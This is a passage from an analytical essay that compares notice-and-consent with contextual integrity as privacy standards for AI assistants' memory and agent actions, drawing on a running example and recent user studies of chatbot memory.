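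Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, describe memory in these terms. They interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they had told assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In their analysis, memory made a disclosure given for one purpose available in every later conversation. Seven participants welcomed not having to repeat themselves, but facts also turned up where people did not want them. One participant had set up a nutrition persona, and when they later asked the same assistant where to have dinner with a friend, it objected that the restaurants didn't fit their diet. Another was planning a trip, and the assistant kept recommending the same wheelchair-taxi company whether or not it was relevant.

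Two participants judged such reminders by their relevance, and one of them also wanted the assistant to explain what information it was using and why. The study is small, and the researchers chose contextual integrity as their framework in advance, so it can't show that the theory describes memory better than a rival theory would. It does show that people can object to what an assistant recalls even when nobody else has learned anything.

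Recall can also change the audience, and then it clearly counts as a flow. If Ana reads her sleep plan aloud to a colleague, she is the sender. But if the assistant puts her treatment into a web search, a form or a message, it has passed the fact to someone new. On a shared account, an assistant may also recall one person's facts in a reply that another person reads. One participant in the study used a sibling's paid ChatGPT account.

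Everything Ana types goes both to the assistant she seems to be talking to and to the company that runs it. Taheri and colleagues found that people disclosed more or less depending on which of the two they had in mind. Six participants found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people, mostly because it didn't judge them. Three thought mainly of the company and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. But the company received Ana's remark when she first made it, so its presence explains why the original disclosure was a flow better than it explains why recalling the remark would be one. A later use raises a new issue if the company does something new with the fact, such as training a model or choosing adverts.

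The change of task is therefore the best basis for judging recall, which means considering how the information is used. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on the formal version, urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, and in 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded". Her example was a company that obtains data by buying the firm that holds it, even where the rules would have restricted or prohibited a transfer between the two. In the online glossary, a flow is still described by five parameters, but norms also specify the purposes for which information may flow. Either version would cover recall, and under either the sleep plan is acceptable because Ana's question about side effects and her request for better sleep both concern looking after her health.

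This also separates a chat assistant from an agent. Suppose the assistant drafts the message to Ana's manager and shows it to Ana first. It uses a health fact for a work task, which may annoy her, but she can delete the sentence and little harm follows. An agent that sends the message itself changes both the task and the audience, and Ana can't take back what her manager has read.

### What would make one standard better?

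Two careful people who apply a standard to the same facts should usually reach the same verdict, preferably before the information flows. Consent does well on this test if the notice is specific, because anyone can compare the use with the wording. Contextual integrity does well where a norm is as settled as the one about psychotherapy notes. It does worse in the second stage, because Nissenbaum does not rank the values that an evaluator has to weigh. She writes that freedom will prevail in some contexts and security in others, depending on the facts and the context's goals, so two honest evaluators can disagree.

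The verdicts should also fit considered judgment, meaning what people think once they know the facts and have had time to reflect. This test favours contextual integrity somewhat unfairly, because Nissenbaum designed the theory to explain what people object to and says it should be judged by how well it does so. A good fit with familiar complaints is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than a good fit with cases she never considered, and agents with memory raise many such cases.

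The remaining criteria conflict. A good standard protects third parties such as Ana's brother, who have no account and no settings. It also lets Ana choose an assistant that remembers much less than usual or shares much more. But the more control Ana has over what her assistant remembers and shares, the more control she has over the information it holds about her brother.

Finally, a standard should resist manipulation by the companies it governs. A company can manipulate consent through defaults, vague wording and so many prompts that people tire of reading them. It can also manipulate contextual norms by advertising its product as a companion that knows everything about its user, so that recalling anything at any time starts to look normal. Nissenbaum mentions Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Facebook had changed norms by changing how information actually flowed. She replies that a practice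 doesn't become legitimate merely because a platform has made it common, but this defense depends on someone carrying out the second stage before people's expectations have shifted. A separate difficulty is deciding who should settle the norm when people disagree.

### Ana's requests by both standards

In the table, Ana has turned on memory after reading a notice that the assistant would use what it remembered "to help with your tasks". The assistant acts without showing her the result first, and the booking is for a hotel room.

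| What the assistant does | Notice and consent | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the sleep plan to her treatment | Acceptable, since the notice describes this kind of use | Acceptable, since a health fact serves a health request and only Ana sees the reply |
| Tells her manager that a health problem caused the delay | Acceptable on a loose reading of "your tasks"; not acceptable if consent must be specific to each purpose | Breach, since employees decide for themselves whether to tell a manager |
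| Enters her treatment on the insurance form | Same split as for the manager | Acceptable if the form asks and the insurer is entitled to an answer; a breach if the assistant volunteers it |
| Gives her diagnosis to the hotel's booking agent | Same split again | Breach, since a hotel does not need it to book a room |
| Stores her brother's debts | He has not agreed, and Ana cannot agree for him | Acceptable while the assistant keeps the fact in confidence to help Ana |
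| Tells someone else about the debts | He has still not agreed | Breach of the confidence in which people discuss their families |

Much of the consent column depends on how strictly one reads the notice. Under a loose reading, Ana's consent covers all of her own tasks, including the message most people would find appalling. Under a strict reading, the assistant would have to ask her separately about the manager, the insurer and the hotel. That would prevent the worst outcome. Consent and contextual integrity would then agree in practice about the manager, because the workplace norm also leaves that decision to Ana.

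On the insurance form, contextual integrity gives the more detailed answer, but the evaluator has to know more: the kind of insurance, the questions on the form and what the insurer may lawfully ask. If Ana is claiming the cost of her treatment, the insurer can't pay without knowing about it. If she is insuring a bicycle, her depression doesn't belong on the form. A question might also be unfair even though the insurer has long asked it. An evaluator can criticise that norm in the second stage, but an agent halfway through a form is poorly placed to do so, and would do better to leave the box empty and ask Ana.

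The two standards differ most clearly over the brother's debts. Consent gives the same answer for storing the fact and passing it on, whether or not the company counts his lack of agreement. Contextual integrity distinguishes the two acts, as people ordinarily do when they accept that Ana talks about her brother but object if her confidant repeats it. Its weakness is the assumption that an assistant resembles a confidant. A friend doesn't keep a searchable record for years on a company's servers, so an evaluator might reasonably also limit how long the assistant keeps the fact.

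### Cases where the verdicts differ

Suppose a voter saves a photo of her completed ballot in her assistant's files, and a campaign's agent offers the assistant fifty dollars for a copy. She understands the offer and accepts it without pressure. The flow is acceptable by the standard of consent, but contextual integrity forbids it, for a reason that has little to do with her own interests. Nissenbaum argues that ballot secrecy protects democracy as well as the individual voter, because elections depend on people choosing freely. Once voters can sell proof of how they voted, an employer or a violent husband can demand the same proof. A law against selling votes would deal with this, as a defender of consent could point out, but the law would then be governing the flow instead of the voter's consent.

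Contextual integrity can also permit a flow that consent forbids. If a clinic's agent reports a patient's tuberculosis to the health authority although the patient has refused permission, the report would be a violation if consent were the only test. It is acceptable under contextual integrity because, as Nissenbaum argues about infectious disease, such reports serve the purposes of health care. Even the GDPR, which takes consent seriously, permits the report, because it accepts legal obligation as a legal basis separate from consent.

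An unusual personal wish is harder to judge. A man who stopped drinking years ago, and is open about it, might instruct his assistant to mention his alcoholism to every client, host and colleague whose agent it deals with, because he wants to reduce the stigma. Most people would tell only friends, and in confidence. Notice and consent allows the flow because he has given a specific instruction about his own information. Under contextual integrity, the flow looks like a breach at first, since both the recipients and the condition of confidence differ from the common norm. The second stage should clear it, because he wants it, it expresses his autonomy, and it hardly harms the purposes of business or hospitality.

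This route reaches the right answer, but the man has to rely on an evaluator to approve something that was arguably his own business, and an assistant that applied only the first stage would refuse him. The best fix is to read the norm more carefully. People believe that nobody else should tell a man's clients that he used to drink without his consent, but few believe that he may not tell them himself. The norm therefore already contains his choice as its transmission principle. One reason for caution is that if enough people volunteered such facts, clients might begin to wonder about anyone who stayed silent, and individual choices would then have changed the situation for everybody else.

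Cases where a person wants stricter limits than the common norm are simpler. One person Taheri and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT without an account so that it couldn't build up a picture of them and judge them. Another was happy for the assistant to remember a wheelchair but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health". A typical user might find both kinds of memory helpful and normal. But nobody else loses when an assistant forgets, so the person's own preference should win, and an ordinary off switch respects it better than any estimate of the common norm. The switch still has to suit the way people think. Of the eight participants who discussed choosing message by message what the assistant could remember, four didn't want to, and one of them explained that they couldn't know in advance what would become relevant.

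### Purpose limitation, the nearest legal relative

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation resembles contextual integrity. Article 5 requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6 lists factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible, including its link to the original purpose, the nature of the data, the possible consequences, and the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the company. Several of these factors closely match steps in Nissenbaum's procedure.

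Purpose limitation also has an advantage over the five-parameter version of the theory because it applies to use. It therefore covers Ana's sleep plan whether or not recall is a flow. Regulators can enforce it, too.

The principle's weakness is that the company chooses the purpose. In the 2015 article, Nissenbaum examines an older version in guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That version also requires a company to state its purposes and keep to them. She calls such principles "a mere shell" unless something outside them restricts which purposes a company may choose. The GDPR's word "legitimate" is one such restriction, and she acknowledges that European regulators have tried to give the principle more substance. But the principle is unusually hard to apply to an assistant, because an assistant's purpose is to help with anything. If the stated purpose is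 "to help with your tasks", the sleep plan, the message to the manager, the form and the hotel booking all fall within it. Regulators can insist on a narrower purpose, but they then need a way to group Ana's tasks, and the obvious way is by social context.

The GDPR also allows the new purpose if the person consents, so consent overrides the compatibility test, whereas contextual integrity would still require the flow to be examined. And the test barely covers roles, because it concerns the relationship between the person and the company that holds the data. The problem with the message to Ana's manager comes from the relationship between Ana and the manager, which the company is not part of.

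In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum preferred the American approach of separate laws for separate sectors to a single European rule because, at their best, such laws embody the norms of each context. But this approach also leaves a gap when people use agents. HIPAA binds covered entities such as hospitals and health insurers, and a general-purpose assistant that Ana uses on her own account normally isn't one. Her remark about depression can therefore lack HIPAA's protection even if her medical record contains the same information.

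## What do surveys show about the norms people hold?

When no law covers Ana's remark, an evaluator using contextual integrity still needs to know what people expect to happen to it. Evaluators who guess may mistake their own habits for everyone's. Asking people whether they care about privacy doesn't help much, since most say yes, and the theory implies that their answer should change with the details of the information flow. Researchers therefore use vignette studies, in which people rate short scenarios whose details vary systematically.

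### From five parameters to a rating

A vignette fills in the parameters of a flow. One version might describe an assistant telling Ana's manager about her depression without asking her. A second might change only the recipient, from her manager to her doctor, and a third might keep the manager but have the assistant ask Ana first. Participants rate how acceptable each version is. A computer usually picks the details at random, so managers appear with consent about as often as without it. The gap between the average ratings for managers and doctors therefore measures how much the recipient matters. A statistical model can estimate the effect of every detail at once, while allowing for people who rate everything harshly.

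Earlier studies also found that people's privacy judgments depended on who received the information. In *Measuring Privacy* (2016), Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum found that people's ratings of supposedly sensitive information varied with the recipient and how they would use it. Noah Apthorpe and colleagues (2018) applied contextual integrity to smart home devices, and Noura Abdi and colleagues later surveyed 1,738 people about home voice assistants. In both studies, how acceptable people found sharing information depended on the recipient and the condition under which it was shared.

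### ChatGPT users and their chat logs

A survey of chatbot users gave a different result. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and showed each 30 vignettes in which an outside organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The vignettes varied seven details, which can combine in 10,080 ways: the recipient, its location, its purpose, the topic of the conversations, whether anyone had asked or informed the user, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying information. Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, both from 0 to 100.

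The average rating was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. The table shows how much each detail changed the appropriateness rating when the others stayed the same.

| Detail | Comparison | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Not informed, against asked for consent in advance | −4.15 |
| Awareness | Informed, against asked for consent in advance | −0.37, not detectable |
| Identifying information | Left in, against removed | −2.03 |
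| Anonymity | Not anonymised, against anonymised | −1.36 |
| Recipient | Six others, against a hospital | −0.23 to +1.28, none detectable |
| Purpose | Seven others, against improving users' experience of AI | −1.41 to +0.41, none detectable |
| Topic | Four topics, against all conversations | −1.50 to +1.47, none detectable |

So people rated an insurance company about the same as a hospital, and personalised advertising about the same as research into the risks of AI. The margins of error are consistent with differences of two or three points, almost as large as the effect of awareness, but not with the large differences we would expect from the earlier studies.

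The table leaves out location because the paper's appropriateness figures for China and the European Union exactly repeat those for a big tech company and a university computer scientist, which looks like a copying error. The paper also prints the t statistic for being informed rather than asked as −5.42, but dividing the estimate by its standard error gives −0.52, and only −0.52 fits the printed p-value of 0.60. The p-value for anonymity is printed as below 0.001 but should be about 0.02. The entry for not being informed, which matters most here, is consistent.

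### Do people want consent after all?

A defender of notice and consent could take these results as vindication. Telling or asking the user had the largest effect of any detail, while the recipient and the purpose, which contextual integrity treats as essential, had no detectable effect. Tran and colleagues conclude that users put procedural safeguards ahead of the recipient's trustworthiness.

They also offer a reading that favours contextual integrity. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information all belong to the transmission principle, one of the theory's five parameters. On this reading, people judged the flows by that parameter, perhaps because they don't yet have settled expectations about who may receive a chat log and so rely on familiar rules.

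Neither reading fits the numbers well. People rated being asked for consent and being informed almost equally, whereas being asked should have rated clearly higher if consent were decisive. People disliked not knowing. The wording may have contributed to the similar ratings, since the vignettes stated that the user had been asked for consent but not that the user had agreed. Asking for consent also didn't make the flows acceptable. When a hospital asked in advance, and the conversations were anonymous and free of identifying details, the estimated rating was only 41. Adding the most favourable estimate for every other detail brings it to about 46, still below the midpoint of the scale.

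The second reading has the opposite problem, because it explains the effect of one parameter but has to explain away the lack of effects from the others. A better defence of contextual integrity is that the analysis could not detect what the theory predicts. The theory claims that a recipient, a purpose and a type of information have to suit one another, not that hospitals are better recipients than insurers in general. It might be acceptable for a hospital to receive conversations about health to assess someone's mental health, but random combinations also produce a hospital that receives conversations about work to fight terrorism. The model estimated a single average effect for hospitals across all these cases, so good matches and absurd ones could cancel out. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't isolate more complex flows without a greater risk of false positives.

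Another part of the same survey suggests that destinations do matter to people. Participants rated their willingness to let chatbots use different kinds of data in exchange for more personalised responses. The average was 62.9 for their chatbot history, but only 34.9 for their search history, 21.4 for their device and 16.6 for their email. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised the figure for email only to 24.7. Participants were close to neutral about letting their chat history be used for search results (47.7) and opposed to using it to make their social media posts more popular (26.6). These gaps are much larger than any in the vignettes, but they are weaker evidence in one respect, because Tran and colleagues added these questions after registering their plan for the study. The questions also measured what people would agree to, which is not quite the same as what they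 find appropriate.

Only the 62.9 figure concerns a case like Ana's sleep plan, in which an assistant uses what she told it to help her. All the vignettes were about passing chat logs to outsiders, so the low ratings are weak evidence of how people view an assistant's own recall.

### What people say about recall

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to testing recall directly. Its 87 participants used their ChatGPT accounts to build a profile and a list of past questions, and added events from the previous month. A language model answered each question twice, once with nine relevant memories about the participant and once with none, and participants chose the answer they would rather receive.

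When models were given an ordinary instruction to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. The rest were ties. When models were told to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, participants slightly preferred the answer with memory, by 43.3% to 40.6%. When models were told to bring in personal context whenever possible, participants preferred the answer without memory, by 49.3% to 34.6%. Under the ordinary instruction, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory, by 48.1% to 36.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it, by 59.5% to 30.7%.

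These figures cover only cases where memory changed the answer substantially, because the researchers selected such pairs. They also measure which answer people liked, which can depend on things unrelated to privacy. The best predictors of a preference for the memory version were more headings and greater length, followed by the relevance of the memories. Participants were told to leave out sensitive information, so the study can't show how Ana would react to a sleep plan that mentioned depression. It does show that people don't treat recall as a benefit in itself, even when the facts are harmless and about them.

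Interviews in *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) help to explain why. The participants used AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship, romance or role-play, and eight of the interviews concentrated on memory. One person was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked if they were okay, because they had been low two days earlier. Another asked for an iced drink, got a reminder to avoid cold things, and complained that the companion "does not respect my current choice." In both cases the companion had remembered correctly, and nobody else had learned anything. Some participants complained instead that companions ignored what they had deliberately told them.

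Guo, He and Quan conclude that permissions to keep, use and mention a fact are separate. Ana might want her assistant to take her treatment into account in the sleep plan without using the word "depression". One participant wanted the companion to ask before each use, while others cared more about being able to inspect, correct and delete what it had stored.

Some programmers made a similar distinction in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people who use ChatGPT for programming. They valued memory that kept track of a software project but were less comfortable when ChatGPT carried personal information into unrelated conversations. The disabled users whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed also judged recall by its relevance, but one reported a problem other than irrelevance. This participant did research for clients, and the assistant began to treat a client's details as the participant's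 own, even listing organisations where the participant had never worked. The interviews also conflict with the vignette results about the purpose of data use. Five participants found it more acceptable for the company to reuse their data if the data was not tied to their identity and the reuse served a collective purpose, such as research.

All of these interview samples are small, and two of the research teams drew on contextual integrity when they designed or interpreted their studies. Still, companion users, programmers and disabled people use assistants for very different things, and people in all three groups objected when an assistant brought up a fact in a task or at a moment it didn't suit. This supports judging an assistant's recall by whether the task has changed. The objections are hard to explain if all that matters is whether the user once turned memory on.

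Surveys that build consent into the question cannot show how much difference consent makes. In *REMORA* (2026), 32 of 50 people answered "yes" or "maybe" to an assistant that would listen to their conversations with consent and help them remember what was said, although 46 were at least slightly concerned about privacy. *REMORA* concludes that people are concerned about control over the record, not about recording as such, but no one rated the same assistant without consent. A better survey would vary consent and ask about use separately from sharing. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) does the second. It asked older adults how comfortable they were with an assistant itself using seven types of data, such as chat history and voice recordings, and separately how comfortable they were with sharing the data with clinicians or with relatives and other carers.

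### The same direction, different limits

Contextual integrity depends on shared expectations, so it matters how far people's ratings agree. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 169 American adults and 61 scenarios in which one person tells others something private. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about the new routine of a woman who survived partner violence. Participants saw nine versions of each message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. The least revealing version of this message said that a friend was "settling into a healthier daily routine". The most revealing gave her name, the park where she jogs and the support organisation she attends.

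Each participant took the role of sender, recipient or data subject throughout. Some read that the sender was writing personally, and others read that the sender's AI assistant was sending the message automatically. Participants accepted or rejected each version.

People became less willing to accept a message as it grew more detailed or more identifiable. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the same ratings, with one scenario removed, in a dataset for testing language models. Participants accepted 73.8% of the vaguest, anonymous messages but only 29.2% of the most detailed ones with names. The researchers had taken all the scenarios from a collection of flows that violate privacy norms, so many people evidently think that a flow that is wrong in full detail can be acceptable in outline.

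Using an AI assistant did not lower acceptance in general. When an assistant shared people's information for them, acceptance fell as names and other identifiers increased, but identifiers made no detectable difference when people shared the information themselves. Ana's manager already knows who she is, so the assistant can't make her message anonymous. It can make the disclosure milder only by sharing fewer details.

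Participants agreed about the direction but not about where the limit should be. In 72% of cases, a person accepted some of a message's nine versions and rejected others. They accepted all nine in 15% of cases and rejected all nine in 13%. The researchers measured agreement among people who had rated the same scenario in the same role, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. When a human sent the message, agreement averaged 0.43 among senders and 0.51 among recipients. When an AI assistant sent it, agreement fell to 0.31 among senders and 0.35 among recipients. Among data subjects, agreement was low whether the sender was a human (0.37) or an AI assistant (0.32), and the difference was not statistically significant.

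The fall in agreement comes from an exploratory analysis, and scores varied widely between scenarios. If it holds up, it matters for contextual integrity, because it means people share less of a norm for an agent's messages than for the same messages from a person. An evaluator could not then assume that the norm for a person's messages also applies to an agent's. The evaluator could not rely on majority opinion either, even if that were the right test, because participants accepted almost exactly half of all the messages.

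People do have limits of their own that carry over from one situation to another, though. In *CIDER*, language models predicted a person's decisions in a new scenario, with either no information about that person or their decisions in up to six earlier scenarios. The earlier decisions improved accuracy by as much as 11.4 percentage points, and the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 72.5%. Wu and colleagues, who studied permissions for a future assistant, likewise found that each person's choices were fairly consistent within a context. They also found that different people often made similar choices, so the amount of agreement probably depends on what a study asks. People may agree more easily on whether a travel tool needs a date of birth than on how much to say about a friend's trauma.

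An assistant could therefore use a shared norm to decide which of two messages is safer, since nearly everyone prefers sharing less detail about a private matter to sharing more. But to decide how much Ana's manager may hear, it could not rely on such a norm and would need to know about Ana herself.

### Do ratings predict what people do?

People seem to act against their stated privacy concerns, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of participants considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that theirs would stay private. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% had discussed their finances and 27% had used it for mental health support.

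Separating the flows resolves part of the paradox. Telling an assistant about a symptom to get advice is one flow, and the company passing the conversation to an insurer is another. Someone can consistently welcome the first and object to the second. This distinction doesn't explain why people disclosed such things while doubting that they would stay private. They may have needed the help enough to take the risk, but the survey did not test this.

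Stated attitudes are a poor guide even to people's other survey answers. *PrivacySIM* combined responses from 1,000 participants in five studies, including those of Tran and Wu, and had nine language models predict each person's answers about sharing data. Given people's demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy, the best model was right 40.4% of the time. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the person's answer or came within 15 points of it on a 100-point scale. Attitudes alone were often not the most useful information. The paper calls the answers "behaviour", but they are what people reported or chose in questionnaires, so attitudes could predict real conduct even less well.

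Some of the difficulty is that people change their minds. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when their preference was strong, and 59% when it was slight, which is not much better than chance. The sample was tiny, but a system that predicts someone's preferences can hardly be expected to match their choices more reliably than they do themselves.

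Watching what people do would not settle which norms they hold either, because many users don't know what their assistant remembers. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) interviewed people about ChatGPT's memory and found that some thought of it as a temporary store for one conversation, others thought of it as part of the model's training data, and some said they did not understand it. In *Biased or Personalized?*, 15 of the 20 participants knew that information could carry over between chats, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. One person in the disability study first learned during the interview that assistants remember things. Someone who keeps using a feature without knowing it exists has not shown that they accept it. To find out what people accept, researchers would have to show them what an agent had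 recalled or shared on their behalf and record whether they let it continue.

There is some evidence that people want ways to undo flows they discover only afterwards. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine imaginary AI agents for managing privacy on their phones and online, and asked them to rank the ideas. The three favourites all dealt with information that people had already shared. One would check in with users from time to time and adjust their past data as their preferences changed. The estimated chance that a participant would prefer it to the lowest-ranked idea was 75%, compared with 80% for the overall favourite.

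This fits the argument that people can't judge a use before they know what it is. But it is an imperfect test, because the nine agents differed in more than timing, and the favourites also did some or all of the work themselves. The study concerned old posts and app data, not an assistant's memory. The storyboards also showed tools that worked, so participants did not have to consider whether an agent could find and remove every copy of what they had shared.

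## Who sets the norm when none is settled or people disagree?

Most people would probably prefer Ana's manager to hear less about her health, but the surveys show little agreement on how much is too much. Anyone who judges a flow by shared norms therefore needs to know what to do when the norm is unfair, missing or disputed, or when the company being judged helped to create it. Critics of contextual integrity have raised all of these problems.

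### When the old norm was unfair

In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel worries that contextual integrity starts from existing practice. He quotes Nissenbaum's view that entrenched norms represent a "settled rationale", which people ought to protect unless they have powerful reasons for change. He objects that norms can also last because they suit the powerful or the existing social order.

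The usual reply is that the second stage of evaluation, which weighs interests, values and purposes, will expose such norms. But an evaluator normally reaches that stage only if a flow departs from the old norm, and van de Poel points out that technology can deepen an injustice without breaking any norm. Suppose landlords have always asked applicants why they left their last home. A tenant could answer in three words, but an agent with a long memory might describe a whole quarrel over the heating. The question and its purpose haven't changed, so an evaluator may find nothing wrong at the first stage, even though landlords now know much more about tenants.

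In *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022), O'Neill proposed extending the theory from privacy to technology in general. In a 2023 reply to van de Poel, she accepts that some harmful changes don't threaten contextual integrity. But in her version, the evaluator considers how a change affects people's goals whether or not it breaks a norm, and as a last step can bring in ethical arguments from outside the theory. That should cover the landlord case, although the judgment would then depend mostly on general ethics.

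O'Neill also thinks that some norms deserve more deference than others. Caution makes most sense when a norm is old and people don't fully understand what it does, and less sense when circumstances have changed. Large enough benefits can outweigh even an ancient practice. For example, an evaluator might approve of artificial wombs, despite everything they would disrupt, if they greatly improved the health of parents and infants. The same reasoning helps in judging agents. Medical confidentiality is very old, so it starts with a strong presumption in its favour. Chat assistants began to remember people across sessions only in about 2024, so a company can claim very little deference for what its users have got used to since.

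### Does the second stage give an answer?

The second stage gives a clear answer about the message to Ana's manager because all the considerations support the same conclusion. A harder case would be if Ana told her assistant, which can message her psychiatrist, that she had stopped taking her medication because of the side effects. Telling the psychiatrist might protect her health, which is the purpose of health care. It would also override her decision, and if people learned that assistants did this, some would stop confiding in them. Nissenbaum doesn't rank these considerations, so two careful evaluators could disagree.

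People might not agree on what health care is for. Nissenbaum lists its values in the United States as relieving suffering, curing illness and promoting health. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, replies that someone observing how that largely market-based system works could just as well list efficient diagnosis, getting drugs to market faster and better communication between doctors and pharmacists. The second list would justify much more sharing. Prégent also finds it unclear whether an evaluator should use the values a context has or the ones it ought to have.

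So the second stage is better at ruling out bad answers than at choosing among defensible ones. Unless there is an emergency, Ana's assistant doesn't have to choose, because it can urge her to tell her psychiatrist and offer to send the message. When reasonable evaluators would disagree and the person concerned is available, asking for her consent has little downside.

### An assistant with no context of its own

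Norms can also be missing. In her 2011 essay, Nissenbaum argues that online activity is subject to the norms of whatever practice it serves. Bank customers can expect the same confidentiality on a website as at the counter, and a company that rents films online should follow the privacy law written for video shops. Where no offline counterpart is obvious, she looks for one with a similar purpose, even if the actions differ. People use both search engines and library catalogues to learn things, so she concludes that search histories deserve the confidentiality of library records. If no counterpart exists, the evaluator derives a norm from the purposes at stake.

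This covers much of what Ana's assistant does. The existing norms of health advice apply to the sleep plan, and those of the workplace apply to the message to her manager. Even Prégent sees no problem with judging a virtual assistant for doctors by the existing norms of health care.

Prégent objects to borrowing a norm from a different context. Nissenbaum defends norms as the product of one context's history and purposes, so it is hard to see why a library's norms should govern a search engine. The choice of comparison can also decide the result. Prégent argues that newspapers, television news and the Yellow Pages also provide public information, and their norm is open access. The newspaper example isn't quite fair, because anyone can read a newspaper, but newspapers don't publish who read which article.

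The objection is more convincing for an AI companion, which can be compared to a friend, a therapist or a diary. A friend may ask on Friday about Wednesday's low mood. A therapist keeps strict confidence, but may have to warn someone if a life is in danger. What someone writes in a diary doesn't come up again unless they reread it. Each comparison fits what some users want from a companion, and the same user may want different things on different days.

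Nissenbaum's essay partly answers this question. A company that calls its service a bank or a university invites people to judge it as one, and she would require it to separate its data along the same lines. By that reasoning, a company that sells a "friend" owes its users a friend's discretion. A company that sells an all-purpose agent makes no such promise. The agent's closest human counterpart may be a personal secretary, who knows about the boss's divorce and budget and keeps each out of letters about the other. On this analogy, an agent would owe Ana general discretion and would also follow the norms of each task.

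But unlike a secretary, who works for the boss, an AI assistant also serves the company that runs it. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes a panel discussion on this problem at a meeting of researchers who use contextual integrity. Participants, including Nissenbaum, worried that the word "agent" can obscure who is acting and whose interests the system serves. An assistant is comparable to a loyal human helper only if somebody enforces its loyalty to the user.

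Prégent concludes that when a technology overturns a context's norms and values, contextual integrity can evaluate it only in hindsight. Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that it is sometimes "impossible to locate the relevant entrenched norms", but replied that other theories of privacy do no better in such cases. Her reply is only partly true of consent, because a developer who relies on consent at least knows to ask for it when an unforeseen use turns up.

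### When people read the norm differently

The sociologist James Rule (2019), in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, doubts that there is usually a single correct norm. He argues that most norms are volatile and contested, particularly in a fast-changing area like privacy, and that people adopt whichever reading suits their existing values. In his view, this flexibility appeals to policymakers who want to calm disputes between companies and privacy advocates, but it hasn't produced clear policies that all sides could accept.

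Nissenbaum herself describes an episode that supports him. In 2012 the Obama White House published a privacy bill of rights, which included the principle that companies should respect the context in which people provide their data. Google and Intel welcomed it, as did privacy groups that usually disagreed with them. Nissenbaum warned that they might not really agree, because each side could understand "context" in its own way.

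Prégent, following Rule, finds that norms conflict even in libraries. Librarians' principles require them to keep borrowing records confidential, but the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, allowed the US government to obtain them. An evaluator who cares most about intellectual freedom will think confidentiality should prevail, while one who cares most about security may choose the Act.

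Contextual integrity can be useful without settling every case, so Rule's critique is less damaging than it first seems. People who disagree about the Patriot Act, for example, can still agree that a librarian shouldn't tell a reader's employer what the reader borrowed. But an agent in the middle of a task can't wait for people to resolve their disagreements, so somebody has to give it a default for disputed cases.

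A default based on the common norm will fail some people badly. Most parents may know where their adult children live, so an assistant that gave a father's agent his daughter's new address would usually do no harm. But if she had moved to escape his violence, sharing the address could get her killed.

Sometimes people whose needs differ have their own settled norm. *The 6th Annual PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Shvartzshnaider, 2024) describes a project to standardise contextual integrity through working groups. The project treats Native American cultures as one of several "edge cases" to fit in with existing practice, which is odd because the theory is supposed to begin with each community's norms. Participants at the 2026 meeting discussed differences between Korean and American expectations, and the strain caused when a system applies one set of rules to everybody.

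An agent could apply a community's own norms instead, but it would first have to know that the person belongs to that community, which they may want to keep private. Letting people choose different rules without giving a reason would be better. The woman hiding from her father should be able to block her address without telling the assistant why.

### When the company shapes the expectation

At the 2026 symposium, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe called the problem of manipulation "context gaming". As Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise his talk, an organisation does this when it shapes people's expectations or exploits cues about the setting, for instance through deceptive design, so that a questionable flow of information seems acceptable. An assistant that chats like a friend while its company mines the conversation for advertising might be an example.

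A company can also change expectations slowly. Its assistant could remember a user's diet this year, use it to recommend restaurants next year, and pass it to the restaurants' booking agents the year after. Each step is close to what people are used to by then, although many would have objected to the last one if it had come first. The second stage doesn't depend on what people are used to, but when change is gradual, there is no obvious point at which to begin it. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) argues that adopting the theory as a legal standard would systematically favour "data-hungry corporations" over individuals.

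Apthorpe would solve this by pairing contextual integrity with data minimisation, a GDPR rule that lets companies use only the personal data they need for a given purpose. Under that rule, an assistant shouldn't include Ana's diagnosis in a message about a deadline, even if everyone has become used to assistants that reveal such details.

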